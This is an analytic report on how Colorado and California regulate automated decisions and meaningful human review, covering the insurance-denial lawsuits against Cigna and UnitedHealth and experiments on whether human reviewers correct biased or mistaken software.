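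Only the business knows how much an output influenced a decision, so the attorney general's draft rules of 6 October presume that it did if the output concerned the affected person, the decision-maker reviewed it and it was consistent with the outcome (Crenshaw, 2026). The business can rebut this with evidence such as an independent review of substantial information, or a fixed cut-off that it applies consistently. Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, is the best account of the draft, although it opposes it.

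Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A well-trained manager and a good screening tool will often refuse the same people, and the better they both are, the more often the presumption will be wrong. That is true, but an outsider can't distinguish this kind of agreement from a manager copying the tool. The business, unlike the applicant, can settle the matter with notes made at the time. A mistaken presumption also does fairly little harm, since it leads to a notice and perhaps a review, not a ban on the software.

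The Chamber also wants the rules to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, arguing that they exercise no discretion. Robodebt is a strong argument against that exemption, because its problem was a fixed rule, written by people, that its software applied. SIFMA (2026), which represents the American securities industry, asked to exempt software that only sorts accounts or applications for human review. The Dutch childcare benefits model did roughly that, and being selected was enough for a family to lose its payments.

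### Notices and corrections

A Colorado business must give clear notice before it uses software in this way. A prominent public notice or a link near the application form is enough. The more useful information comes after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal, a termination or much worse terms. Within 30 days of the decision, the business must provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it;
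- a simple way to request the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used;
- an explanation of the person's rights and how to use them.

The law doesn't mention reasons, so a landlord could describe the decision ("we refused your application") and the software's role ("it gave you a score, which we considered") without saying why the score was low. In August, the attorney general's first draft rules, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), addressed this by requiring the principal reasons "with specificity". They also stated, much as the federal credit circulars withdrawn in 2025 had, that a business that cannot explain how the software influenced the decision does not comply.

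The draft required little specificity, though, and accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficient reason. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the October version, wants more specific reasons. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill gives the example of an employer that rejects an applicant for having four recorded months of experience when it requires twelve. An applicant who learns this can check whether the record is right, whether the employer applied its criterion properly and whether the inference is fair, which she couldn't do if the only reason given were "employment information".

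People can also ask for the personal data used in the decision and have factual errors corrected, but they cannot demand correction of "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the court judgment in Ana's file belongs to someone else, the lender has to correct it. She cannot use this right to dispute a prediction that she will default, even if the prediction is plainly unreasonable. The August draft reduced this problem by requiring the business to repeat the decision with the corrected data, which may produce a new score, but she still needs human review when the data is accurate and the prediction is wrong.

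The August draft also made some errors easier to prove. If the business got the data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's statement that the data is wrong is enough. France's 1978 law similarly put the burden of proof on the holder of the file.

### What counts as a meaningful review

Few laws define human review as closely as SB 26-189. The deployer must designate a reviewer who meets all the conditions in the left column. The right column gives invented examples of reviews that would fail.

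| What the law requires | A review that would fail |
|---|---|
| Authority to approve, modify or override the decision | An assistant can only pass complaints to the manager who refused the application |
| Considering relevant, available primary evidence | The reviewer reads the score but not the payslips |
| Training to conduct the review | A temporary worker starts the same morning with no instructions |
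| Not defaulting to the system's output | The reviewer confirms every result unless the applicant proves it wrong |
| Enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations and its categories of inputs | The reviewer doesn't know that the tool ignores income from abroad |
| Enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output | The screen shows "48 out of 100" and nothing else |

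The reviewer does not need the source code, the model's weights or other trade secrets. The Dutch officials who opened childcare benefit files without knowing why the model had selected them would have failed on the last point.

The definition does not address the time spent on a review or the reviewer's independence. The August draft required, whenever feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. It barred managers from steering the reviewer or retaliating, and it barred the use of other decision software to assist the review. The business had 45 days to reply with reasons specific to the evidence, and had to keep a record of the reviewer's training, the evidence, the justification and the times of the review. Those times would reveal a reviewer who spends two minutes on each file, but only to someone with access to the records.

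One example in the August draft fits poorly with the law's definition of a review. A shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card, and the reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The reviewer can stop there, without looking at the underlying evidence. Yet under the law's definition, a review must consider relevant, available primary evidence and not default to the software's output. A reviewer who confirms only that the software followed its rule learns little about whether the rule suited the case. The draft called for more where the software lacked important information or the circumstances were unusual, which should help Ana if she sends in her permanent contract.

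### "Commercially reasonable"

SB 26-189 does not define the phrase that limits the right to review. In the August draft, the Colorado Department of Law listed seven factors to weigh together: the type of review, the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the value of looking at the evidence, the business's size and capacity, the cost and feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified reviewers. The business would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was not reasonable.

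The draft presumed that a review was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. In its example, software predicts that a low-income tenant will not pay the rent, and the property company doesn't renew the lease. The company would have to review the case unless it could show that a review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

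There is a sensible case for limiting human review, since fully investigating every refused store card might cost more than the card is worth, and a small charity cannot keep trained reviewers on call. But some of the factors reward the wrong behaviour. A company that replaces its loan officers with software can then argue that it has no qualified reviewers. A regulator could answer that the company created the shortage itself, although neither the law nor the August draft said so.

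### Who enforces it

Only the attorney general can enforce the law's duties. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, and ArentFox Schiff puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. If the attorney general considers a violation curable, the business first receives a notice and has 60 days to fix it. A business that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly may lose this chance, and the cure provision expires on 1 January 2030.

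The law creates no private right to sue, so if a landlord ignores a rejected tenant's request for review, the tenant can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue over it. The cure period also gives businesses less reason to comply before someone complains, since the first consequence of a curable mistake may only be an order to correct it.

Staffing may matter more than the size of the penalties. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the law in the financial year 2026–27, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has brought and how many cure periods it has offered, so the effect of this staffing level will be visible.

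### Objections to the October draft

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* accepted comments until the public hearing on 26 October. The law requires final rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect, and Crenshaw expected them only shortly before that date. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication to comply or, failing that, for the duties to be phased in. In its cover letter, the department promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also complained about the short timeline and conflicts with existing laws.

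The complaint about timing is fair, because a business can hardly write its notices and train its reviewers for rules it has not seen. The complaint is weaker for the core duties, which have been in the law since May.

Businesses also objected to how much they would have to disclose. The October draft required them to name every source of personal data, including the sources a data broker used. Crenshaw would let them give categories instead, such as "public records". Without the source's name, someone whose file contains another person's court case can correct one landlord's copy, but the same error may appear in the next landlord's. Still, tracing every earlier source could be a great deal of work for a company that buys data from many brokers.

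The draft also treated a person's score as personal data that the business must hand over on request. Crenshaw fears that people could use scores to work out how a model operates. One score reveals very little about a model, although an organised group could collect thousands.

Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) commented jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. EPIC's Kara Williams called the draft a step forward in some respects but told the hearing that many of its rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility for causing" harm.

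### The federal lawsuit

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the order singled out Colorado's 2024 Act. The AI company xAI sued over the same Act in April 2026, a month before Colorado replaced it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, describes enforcement as suspended because of the suit. The suspension probably does not cover the new law. In September the attorney general's office still gave 1 January 2027 as the starting date and was preparing rules for it, and a suit against the old duties does not automatically apply to different ones. Opponents could still challenge the new law directly.

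### California exempts decisions with real human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote California's regulations under the state's general privacy law. The agency set 1 January 2027 as the date for complying with the rules on automated decisions, though some summaries give other dates.

The regulations on automated decisions apply when software replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison of the two states' rules for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists three requirements for real human involvement. The person must understand what the output means and how to use it, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the power to change the decision based on that review. If all three are met, the regulations do not apply.

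A company can therefore avoid California's duties by adding a reviewer, which is also the weakness of Article 22. California's test is at least written down, while European judges have had to work one out case by case. Colorado avoids the problem at the first stage because its law still applies when a competent person used the software's output.

California's regulations also cover fewer organisations than Colorado's rules. They apply to a business only if it has annual revenue above about $28 million, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's rules have no size threshold and include nonprofits. California's list of covered subjects omits insurance and public benefits. Its regulations apply to the "provision or denial" of a service, while Colorado's rules also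 cover some decisions about prices and terms.

### Opting out or appealing

A Californian business must give people a notice explaining its system before using it. The notice must state what kinds of personal information affect the output, how the business uses the output, what role any human plays and how the business decides about people who opt out. Instead of an opt-out, the business may offer an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. For some decisions, including hiring and admissions, it needs to offer neither if it uses the system only to assess whether people can do the work or the course, and the system does so without unlawful discrimination.

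An opt-out is an unusual remedy because it works before anything has gone wrong. A person who opts out doesn't have to discover an error, understand it and persuade someone to correct it. But she has to choose without knowing how the software would have treated her. Suppose a landlord's software wrongly refuses 4 of every 100 reliable tenants with ordinary records and 40 of every 100 with unusual ones, such as income from abroad. The landlord's staff wrongly refuse 10 in both groups, and half of those whom the software wrongly refuses win an appeal. (All these figures are invented.)

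| Wrong refusals per 100 reliable tenants | Software alone | Software, then appeal | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Unusual records | 40 | 20 | 10 |

Tenants with ordinary records do best with an appeal, and those with unusual records do best by opting out. But the business chooses which to offer, and it need not choose the one that suits the tenant. The result for appeals also assumes that every tenant who is wrongly refused will appeal. If only one in five did, an appeal would spare 4 of the 40 tenants with unusual records, and opting out would have a larger advantage for those who think of it.

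People also have a right to information about the system's logic. According to Zweifel-Keegan, a business must on request explain the system's purpose, how it processed the person's information (including the parameters and the specific output), the outcome, and how the business used the output. This explanation is specific, closer to the EU Court of Justice's standard in the Dun & Bradstreet case than to four phrases on an American credit notice, and it goes further than the wording of Colorado's law. The regulations on automated decisions contain no correction right, but California's privacy law has a general one.

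### Firing by software

A separate California law, SB 947, bars employers from relying solely on software to fire or discipline workers. If software is the main basis for such a decision, a human must corroborate it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027.

A corroboration requirement deals with the situation that California's privacy regulations handle worst, in which a person takes part but relies mostly on the machine. Suppose a warehouse system reports that a worker scanned too few parcels. Corroboration ought to mean checking that report against other evidence, as a manager would by inspecting the worker's scanner and finding that it had been broken for two days. Simply agreeing with the report adds no evidence. The Amsterdam appeal court looked for something similar when it asked Uber to show what its staff had examined beyond the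 software's signal.

### A rejected tenant in both states

Nadia applies for an apartment on 2 January 2027, and the landlord refuses her two days later. Its screening software gave her 48 out of 100, mainly because of an eviction case in the court records. Whether she has any rights under the two sets of rules depends on what happened in the landlord's office:

| How the landlord decided | Colorado | California (large landlords only) |
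|---|---|---|
| The software refused her and nobody looked | Covered | Covered |
| A manager glanced at the score and confirmed it | Covered | Covered, because the manager analysed nothing |
| A manager studied the whole file and gave the score real weight | Covered | Not covered |
| A manager refused her over her income and looked at the score afterwards | Not covered, though the landlord may have to prove it | Not covered |

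In Colorado, the landlord has until 3 February to send its account of the decision. If the eviction case concerned someone else, Nadia can have the record corrected. She may also be entitled to a federal notice because of the screening report, and to dispute the entry with the agency that supplied it.

Suppose the case was Nadia's, but the court dismissed it because she had paid her rent all along. The record is accurate, at least if it includes the dismissal, and she cannot demand a correction of the score. She can ask for a human review and submit the court's order. The lease-renewal example in the August draft supports her, because the tenant had also been cleared of violations that still counted against him in the data, and the reviewer had to consider the evidence. But the landlord could argue that the presumption in favour of a review does not apply to her. Being refused one apartment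 is not as severe or irreversible as losing the home she lives in, and she can apply elsewhere.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Under the August draft, the landlord could take 45 days to send Nadia her data and another 45 to complete the review. With the 30 days for the first notice, the process could last 120 days, until 4 May. The draft did require businesses to suspend an adverse outcome during a review "where possible", but few landlords will agree that it is possible to leave an apartment empty for months. Someone else will have moved in by May, so a successful review may only help Nadia get a different apartment.

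If Nadia applies to a large landlord in California that uses software to make decisions without human involvement, she gets a notice before the decision that court records affect her score. If the landlord offers an opt-out, she can have her application handled another way and explain the dismissed case from the start. That could help her get the apartment, provided she reads the notice and realises that an old case she won might count against her. Otherwise, the opt-out is of little use once she has been refused, and a landlord that offers it does not have to offer an appeal as well. She can still ask how the software calculated her score of 48 and use the answer when she applies elsewhere.

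## Doctors' sign-off on automated health insurance denials

Colorado's new law largely exempts many health insurers, and California's privacy regulations don't cover insurance. But older American laws and health insurers' own contracts often require a doctor to make or approve a denial. In principle, this protects patients better than a right to human review, because a professional considers the case before the denial is issued and the patient doesn't have to ask. Lawsuits against two large insurers, Cigna and UnitedHealth, will test whether doctors actually considered the cases.

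### Fifty denials in ten seconds

When an American doctor bills an insurer for a test, the claim carries one code for the test and another for the patient's diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", compares the two. Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023) describes how the software flags a claim if Cigna does not accept that test for that diagnosis. Company doctors then sign off on the denials in batches. The tests and treatments the system checks typically cost a few hundred dollars each.

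ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors could reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to figures quoted in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*, the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and one doctor denied about 60,000 in a single month. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna doctor's description: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

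Some claims may have received more than the average of 1.2 seconds, but few could have been reviewed carefully. At that average, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. Spending two minutes each on just 1% of the claims would have used up all 100 hours, so at least 99% must have received less than two minutes. Giving every claim two minutes would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months.

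Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. That is a good reason to automate approvals, but it doesn't explain why doctors should sign refusals without reading the patient's file. A doctor may have ordered the test because of a symptom or a family history that the code doesn't capture, and nobody will find that out without opening the file. Cigna could argue that the file adds nothing when the codes don't match, which may be true if someone simply typed the wrong code.

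Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna told the court that the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead. The judge rejected the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the specific plan terms that entitled them to payment, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*. Courthouse News reports that the judge also dismissed three patients because Cigna said PxDx had not handled their claims. If Cigna is right, these patients sued over software that played no part in their denials, and only Cigna could have told them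 that. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from August lists two named plaintiffs and asks for more time to prepare the case.

### A predicted date of discharge

The UnitedHealth case concerns Medicare Advantage patients who need care after leaving hospital, often in a nursing facility. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage provides it through private plans. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long these patients will stay in care.

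Suppose Rosa, who is 81, enters a nursing facility with a broken hip. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the nH Predict software compares her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. The patients allege that if it predicts a 20-day stay, UnitedHealth stops paying after about 20 days, whatever her doctor recommends. They also allege that the company set its employees a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the prediction. For Rosa, 1% is less than five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, it would give staff a strong reason to follow the software.

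UnitedHealth Group denies all this. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that helps staff arrange things like home care before a patient leaves. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether a patient's stay meets Medicare's criteria, one of about 122 doctors decides. The company says these doctors apply the criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict.

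Yet the tool could influence refusals even if every doctor does that. UnitedHealth says coordinators also use it to help schedule reviews of a patient's stay, though they have the final say over the dates. If the prediction leads to more reviews, Rosa has more chances of being wrongly refused. Suppose each review carries a 5% risk of a wrong refusal. The risk of at least one is then about 10% over two reviews and 23% over five. The Dutch childcare benefits model had a similar influence because it was used to select people for officials to inspect.

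A Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase supports the patients' suspicion but doesn't show how much the software contributed, because UnitedHealth took on naviHealth's review services at the same time.

In February 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law on these plans (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The surviving claims rest on a promise in UnitedHealth's insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions", so an insurer that had promised less might have had the whole lawsuit dismissed.

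The judge also excused the patients from first completing Medicare's four levels of appeal. They allege that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins, and pays the few claims that get close to the final level so that none reaches a court. At that early stage, the judge took this as true and considered further appeals futile. If the allegation is right, the appeals have the same weakness as the Robodebt tribunal rulings, which corrected single decisions while the agency kept making new ones.

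Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial and gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. In September, the same judge gave the patients' experts more time and asked both sides to propose extensions to other deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026).

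### 3.6 million untested denials

Insurers often require prior authorisation, which means they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, uses the insurers' reports to the government. The numbers of appeals below are calculated from its percentages and rounded.

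| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Number | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 100% |
| Appealed to the insurer | 470,000 | 11.5% |
| Overturned in full or in part | 380,000 | 9.3% |
| Upheld | 90,000 | 2.2% |
| Never appealed | 3.6 million | 88.5% |

Patients appealed just over one in ten denials and won 80.7% of those appeals. The figures don't show how many of the requests were assessed by software, or how many were for nursing stays.

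Denial rates are also hard to compare between insurers. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024, the highest rate among the large insurers, while Elevance denied only 4.2%. But Elevance required authorisation far more often, handling 3.0 requests per member against UnitedHealth's 1.0. Multiplying the denial rate by the requests per member gives about 13 denials per 100 members at each company.

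People who appeal are not a random sample of those denied, so the reversal rate on appeal doesn't show that about 80% of all denials are wrong. In their complaint, the patients say that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal and treat that figure as the software's "error rate". UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) objects that the figure appears to come from the whole market. The next table shows two invented situations, each with 1,000 denials, in which appeals always reach the correct result.

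| | 200 denials are wrong | 800 denials are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials that patients appeal | 93 (47%) | 93 (12%) |
| Correct denials that patients appeal | 22 (3%) | 22 (11%) |
| Appeals that succeed | 81% | 81% |

The published figures are consistent with patients and their doctors mostly knowing which denials are worth appealing, but also with them appealing almost at random. The share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if every denial that was not appealed was correct, to 98%, if all of those were wrong.

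The first situation seems more plausible, since a doctor is unlikely to spend an afternoon on a hopeless appeal. But someone as ill as Rosa may be unable to appeal even with a strong case, and she has to leave the facility or pay for it herself while an appeal is pending. Former Cigna employees said the company knew many patients would rather pay a bill of a few hundred dollars than appeal. KFF adds that some successful appeals may only supply documents missing from the first request, so the insurer's first decision may have been reasonable given the documents it had.

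The complaint also says that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study cited in its footnote covers a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. The appeal rate for prior authorisation denials in Medicare Advantage is more than 50 times as high, though still low enough for an insurer to save money by refusing too many requests.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

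Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require the insurer to consider the patient's medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. KFF notes that insurers have had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria since 2024. The Medicare agency, CMS, told insurers in February 2024 guidance that they may use software to predict a length of stay but may not end a patient's care on the prediction alone. In Rosa's case, someone would have to check whether she can walk safely before UnitedHealth stops paying on day 20.

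California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. They must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances, which a doctor who approves 50 denials in ten seconds could not do. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect it.

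Other states have passed similar laws. Since September 2025, Texas has barred reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal "wholly or partly", and its insurance commissioner can audit how they use such systems. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to personally review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity and exercise independent judgment. The Texas wording may not cover tools like nH Predict, because it is unclear whether software that only brings forward the date of a review "partly" makes the refusal that follows.

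These state laws leave many patients unprotected. They probably can't help Rosa, for the same reason that ended most of the claims against UnitedHealth. They also generally don't apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire a company such as Cigna to handle the claims.

Medicare has begun testing automated review in its traditional programme, which had rarely required prior authorisation. The WISeR pilot started in January 2026 in six states and covers selected services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or abuse, such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds. Private companies use AI and other technology to assess requests, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work. This gives the companies a reason to refuse more requests and to hurry the clinicians, much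 as the Dutch tax authorities had a reason to reclaim as much as possible.

### Evidence that a doctor really decided

None of these laws sets a minimum time for each case or a maximum caseload, so regulators need other ways to tell whether a doctor made the decision or only signed it. Time logs can expose the worst practices. The 1.2 seconds per case at Cigna would be very unlikely to pass the Amsterdam appeal court's test of whether human involvement was more than symbolic. A long logged time is much weaker evidence of a real review, since a doctor can leave a file open without reading it.

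Caseload limits are harder to get around. The Cigna doctor who denied 60,000 claims in a month would have had about ten seconds for each, even working eight hours a day on nothing else. A limit would have prevented that without anyone having to study logs afterwards. But the right limit depends on the work, because checking a code takes less time than judging whether Rosa can go home.

Override rates would show how often doctors approve care that the software or a coordinator flagged. For nH Predict, an auditor could also compare predicted and actual stays. Patients recover at different speeds, so if payment nearly always stopped on the predicted day, staff were probably following the tool. UnitedHealth could reply that staff used the prediction to plan the discharge and the plan worked. The auditor would then need to know how long similar patients stayed before 2019, and what happened to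 staff who let patients stay longer than predicted.

The patients can now obtain much of this. In March 2026, the *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over its claims procedures since 2017, performance and pay records for care coordinators and medical directors, and documents from its internal AI review board. The company must also name the people who developed nH Predict and produce documents on how the tool works, its intended purpose and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgment. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* adds that the company must name the staff involved in denials for 300 patients. It does not have to hand over the source code. This exception is sensible, because the code would show how nH Predict reaches an estimate of 20 days but not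 whether a doctor felt free to allow 30.

These records don't show whether the refusals were medically right. To find out, independent doctors would have to review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. A sample of 1,000 would give the share of wrong denials to within about three percentage points. In a 2022 report, the US health department's inspector general did this with 250 prior authorisation denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of them met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the success rate of appeals, but at that rate the insurers would have wrongly refused more than 500,000 requests in 2024.

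## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct machine errors

Records can show whether UnitedHealth's doctors studied a case before refusing care, but not whether careful study leads to better decisions. Experiments can test this, because researchers know how each case turned out and can compare people, software and the two together. In the best-known studies, people made better predictions with the software's advice than without it, but worse ones than the software made alone.

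### When review reduces errors

Suppose software decides wrongly in a share *e* of cases. Reviewers correct a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly overturn a share *w* of the correct decisions. The error rate after review is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they add. Suppose, using invented figures, that the machine is wrong in 10% of cases (*e*), and that reviewers correct 40% of its errors (*c*) but wrongly change 5% of its correct decisions (*w*). Reviewers then miss errors in 6% of cases and add new ones in 4.5%, so the final error rate is 10.5%, slightly worse than with no review. The 5% rate of bad corrections matters because the machine makes nine correct decisions for every wrong one. Review lowers the error rate only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 9 here, so these reviewers would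 have to correct more than 45% of the errors.

The same reviewers can do better if they see only the cases people complain about. Suppose 80 of 1,000 people complain, and half of them are right.

| | Review of all 1,000 decisions | Review of 80 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions the reviewers see | 100 | 40 |
| Errors they correct (40%) | 40 | 16 |
| Correct decisions they see | 900 | 40 |
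| Errors they add (5%) | 45 | 2 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 105 | 86 |

Reviewers could also spend twelve times as long on each complaint, and the complaint may contain a fact the software lacked, so *c* should rise. But 60 people with wrong decisions never complain, so their decisions are not reviewed. The advantage also depends on complainants being right more often than people chosen at random would be. If only 10% of complainants were right, review would again add slightly more errors than it removed. The high success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals suggests that people who appeal are right more often than that.

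The formula counts all errors equally, though some may be worse than others. If reviewers see only refused loans, an error they miss leaves Ana without a loan she should have had, while an error they add gives a loan to someone who will default. If a wrong refusal counts as twice as harmful as a wrong approval, review reduces the harm per 100 refusals from 20 to 16.5, even though it increases the number of errors.

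### Predicting who will break the terms of release

Many American judges see a computer's risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how people use such scores. They recruited 554 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked each to estimate how likely 25 real defendants were to be rearrested or miss a court date. Participants earned up to $2 extra for accuracy. Courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew what each had gone on to do. Some participants also saw the software's score.

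In this table, a false alarm is a high-risk prediction, using a 50% threshold, for a defendant who kept to the terms of release.

| | People alone | People who saw the score | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 1,000 defendants who kept to the terms | 177 | 148 | 101 |
| Average accuracy score (1 is perfect) | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |

People predicted better with the score than without it, but worse than the software alone. The software produced 101 false alarms per 1,000, and people using its score produced 148. They must therefore have added at least 47 false alarms, and more if they corrected any of the software's. If they corrected 40, for example, they added 87.

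Participants also could not tell when to trust themselves or the software. The more confident they were, the worse they did, and their ratings of the software's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had performed on the cases they saw.

Participants also predicted a higher risk than the software more often for black defendants (30% of predictions) than for white defendants (22%). Green and Chen traced this difference to facts such as previous arrests, which were more common among the black defendants, and found no separate effect of race. However, when the software's score was higher than what people had estimated without it, seeing the score raised participants' estimates about a quarter more strongly for black defendants than for white defendants.

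Green and Chen stress that these participants weren't judges, but judges in real courts also depart from risk scores. From 2011, Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but the share that judges released on those terms rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back towards its old level. The judges often disagreed with the tool, but these figures don't show who was right about any particular defendant.

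### Recruiters and bankers with biased software

In summer 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Germany and Italy, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". As a stand-in for a job, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. They also decided how much of a sum of money to repay to a lender. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. One group chose without advice. A second group had advice from "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from "generic" software that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The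 researchers warned the third group that relying on this software could lead them to discriminate.

Without advice from software, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The fair software removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. With the generic software, they favoured men. Despite the warning, they were as likely to follow the generic software as the fair software.

Participants followed neither of them closely. Even when the software rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is good, rather than to automation bias. In the formula, *w* was high because the professionals rejected so much good advice, but *c* was low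 because the discrimination in the advice still carried over into their choices.

The payment may have contributed to this, because the generic software predicted performance somewhat better than the fair version in the researchers' checks, which gave participants who wanted to earn more a reason to use it. Real companies can create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

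### Following advice that fits

Reviewers may also treat the same advice differently depending on whether they already agree with it. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), researchers gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition. This tendency can help when the software is wrong and the officer's intuition is right, but it also makes fair software less likely to correct a biased officer.

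Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both automation bias and this kind of selective following. Their participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They followed it no more readily when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a human expert or an algorithm.

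A third experiment, conducted with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits affair, found neither automation bias nor selective following. The researchers suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness might fade, and the result might not hold at other times.

Reviewers who follow software selectively can turn evenly spread errors into discrimination. If software wrongly refuses 100 Germans and 100 Italians, and a reviewer corrects 60 of the refusals for Germans but only 20 for Italians, then 40 Germans and 80 Italians remain wrongly refused, even though the software made no distinction between the two groups. A company that publishes only the reviewer's overall correction rate, 40%, would hide this disparity.

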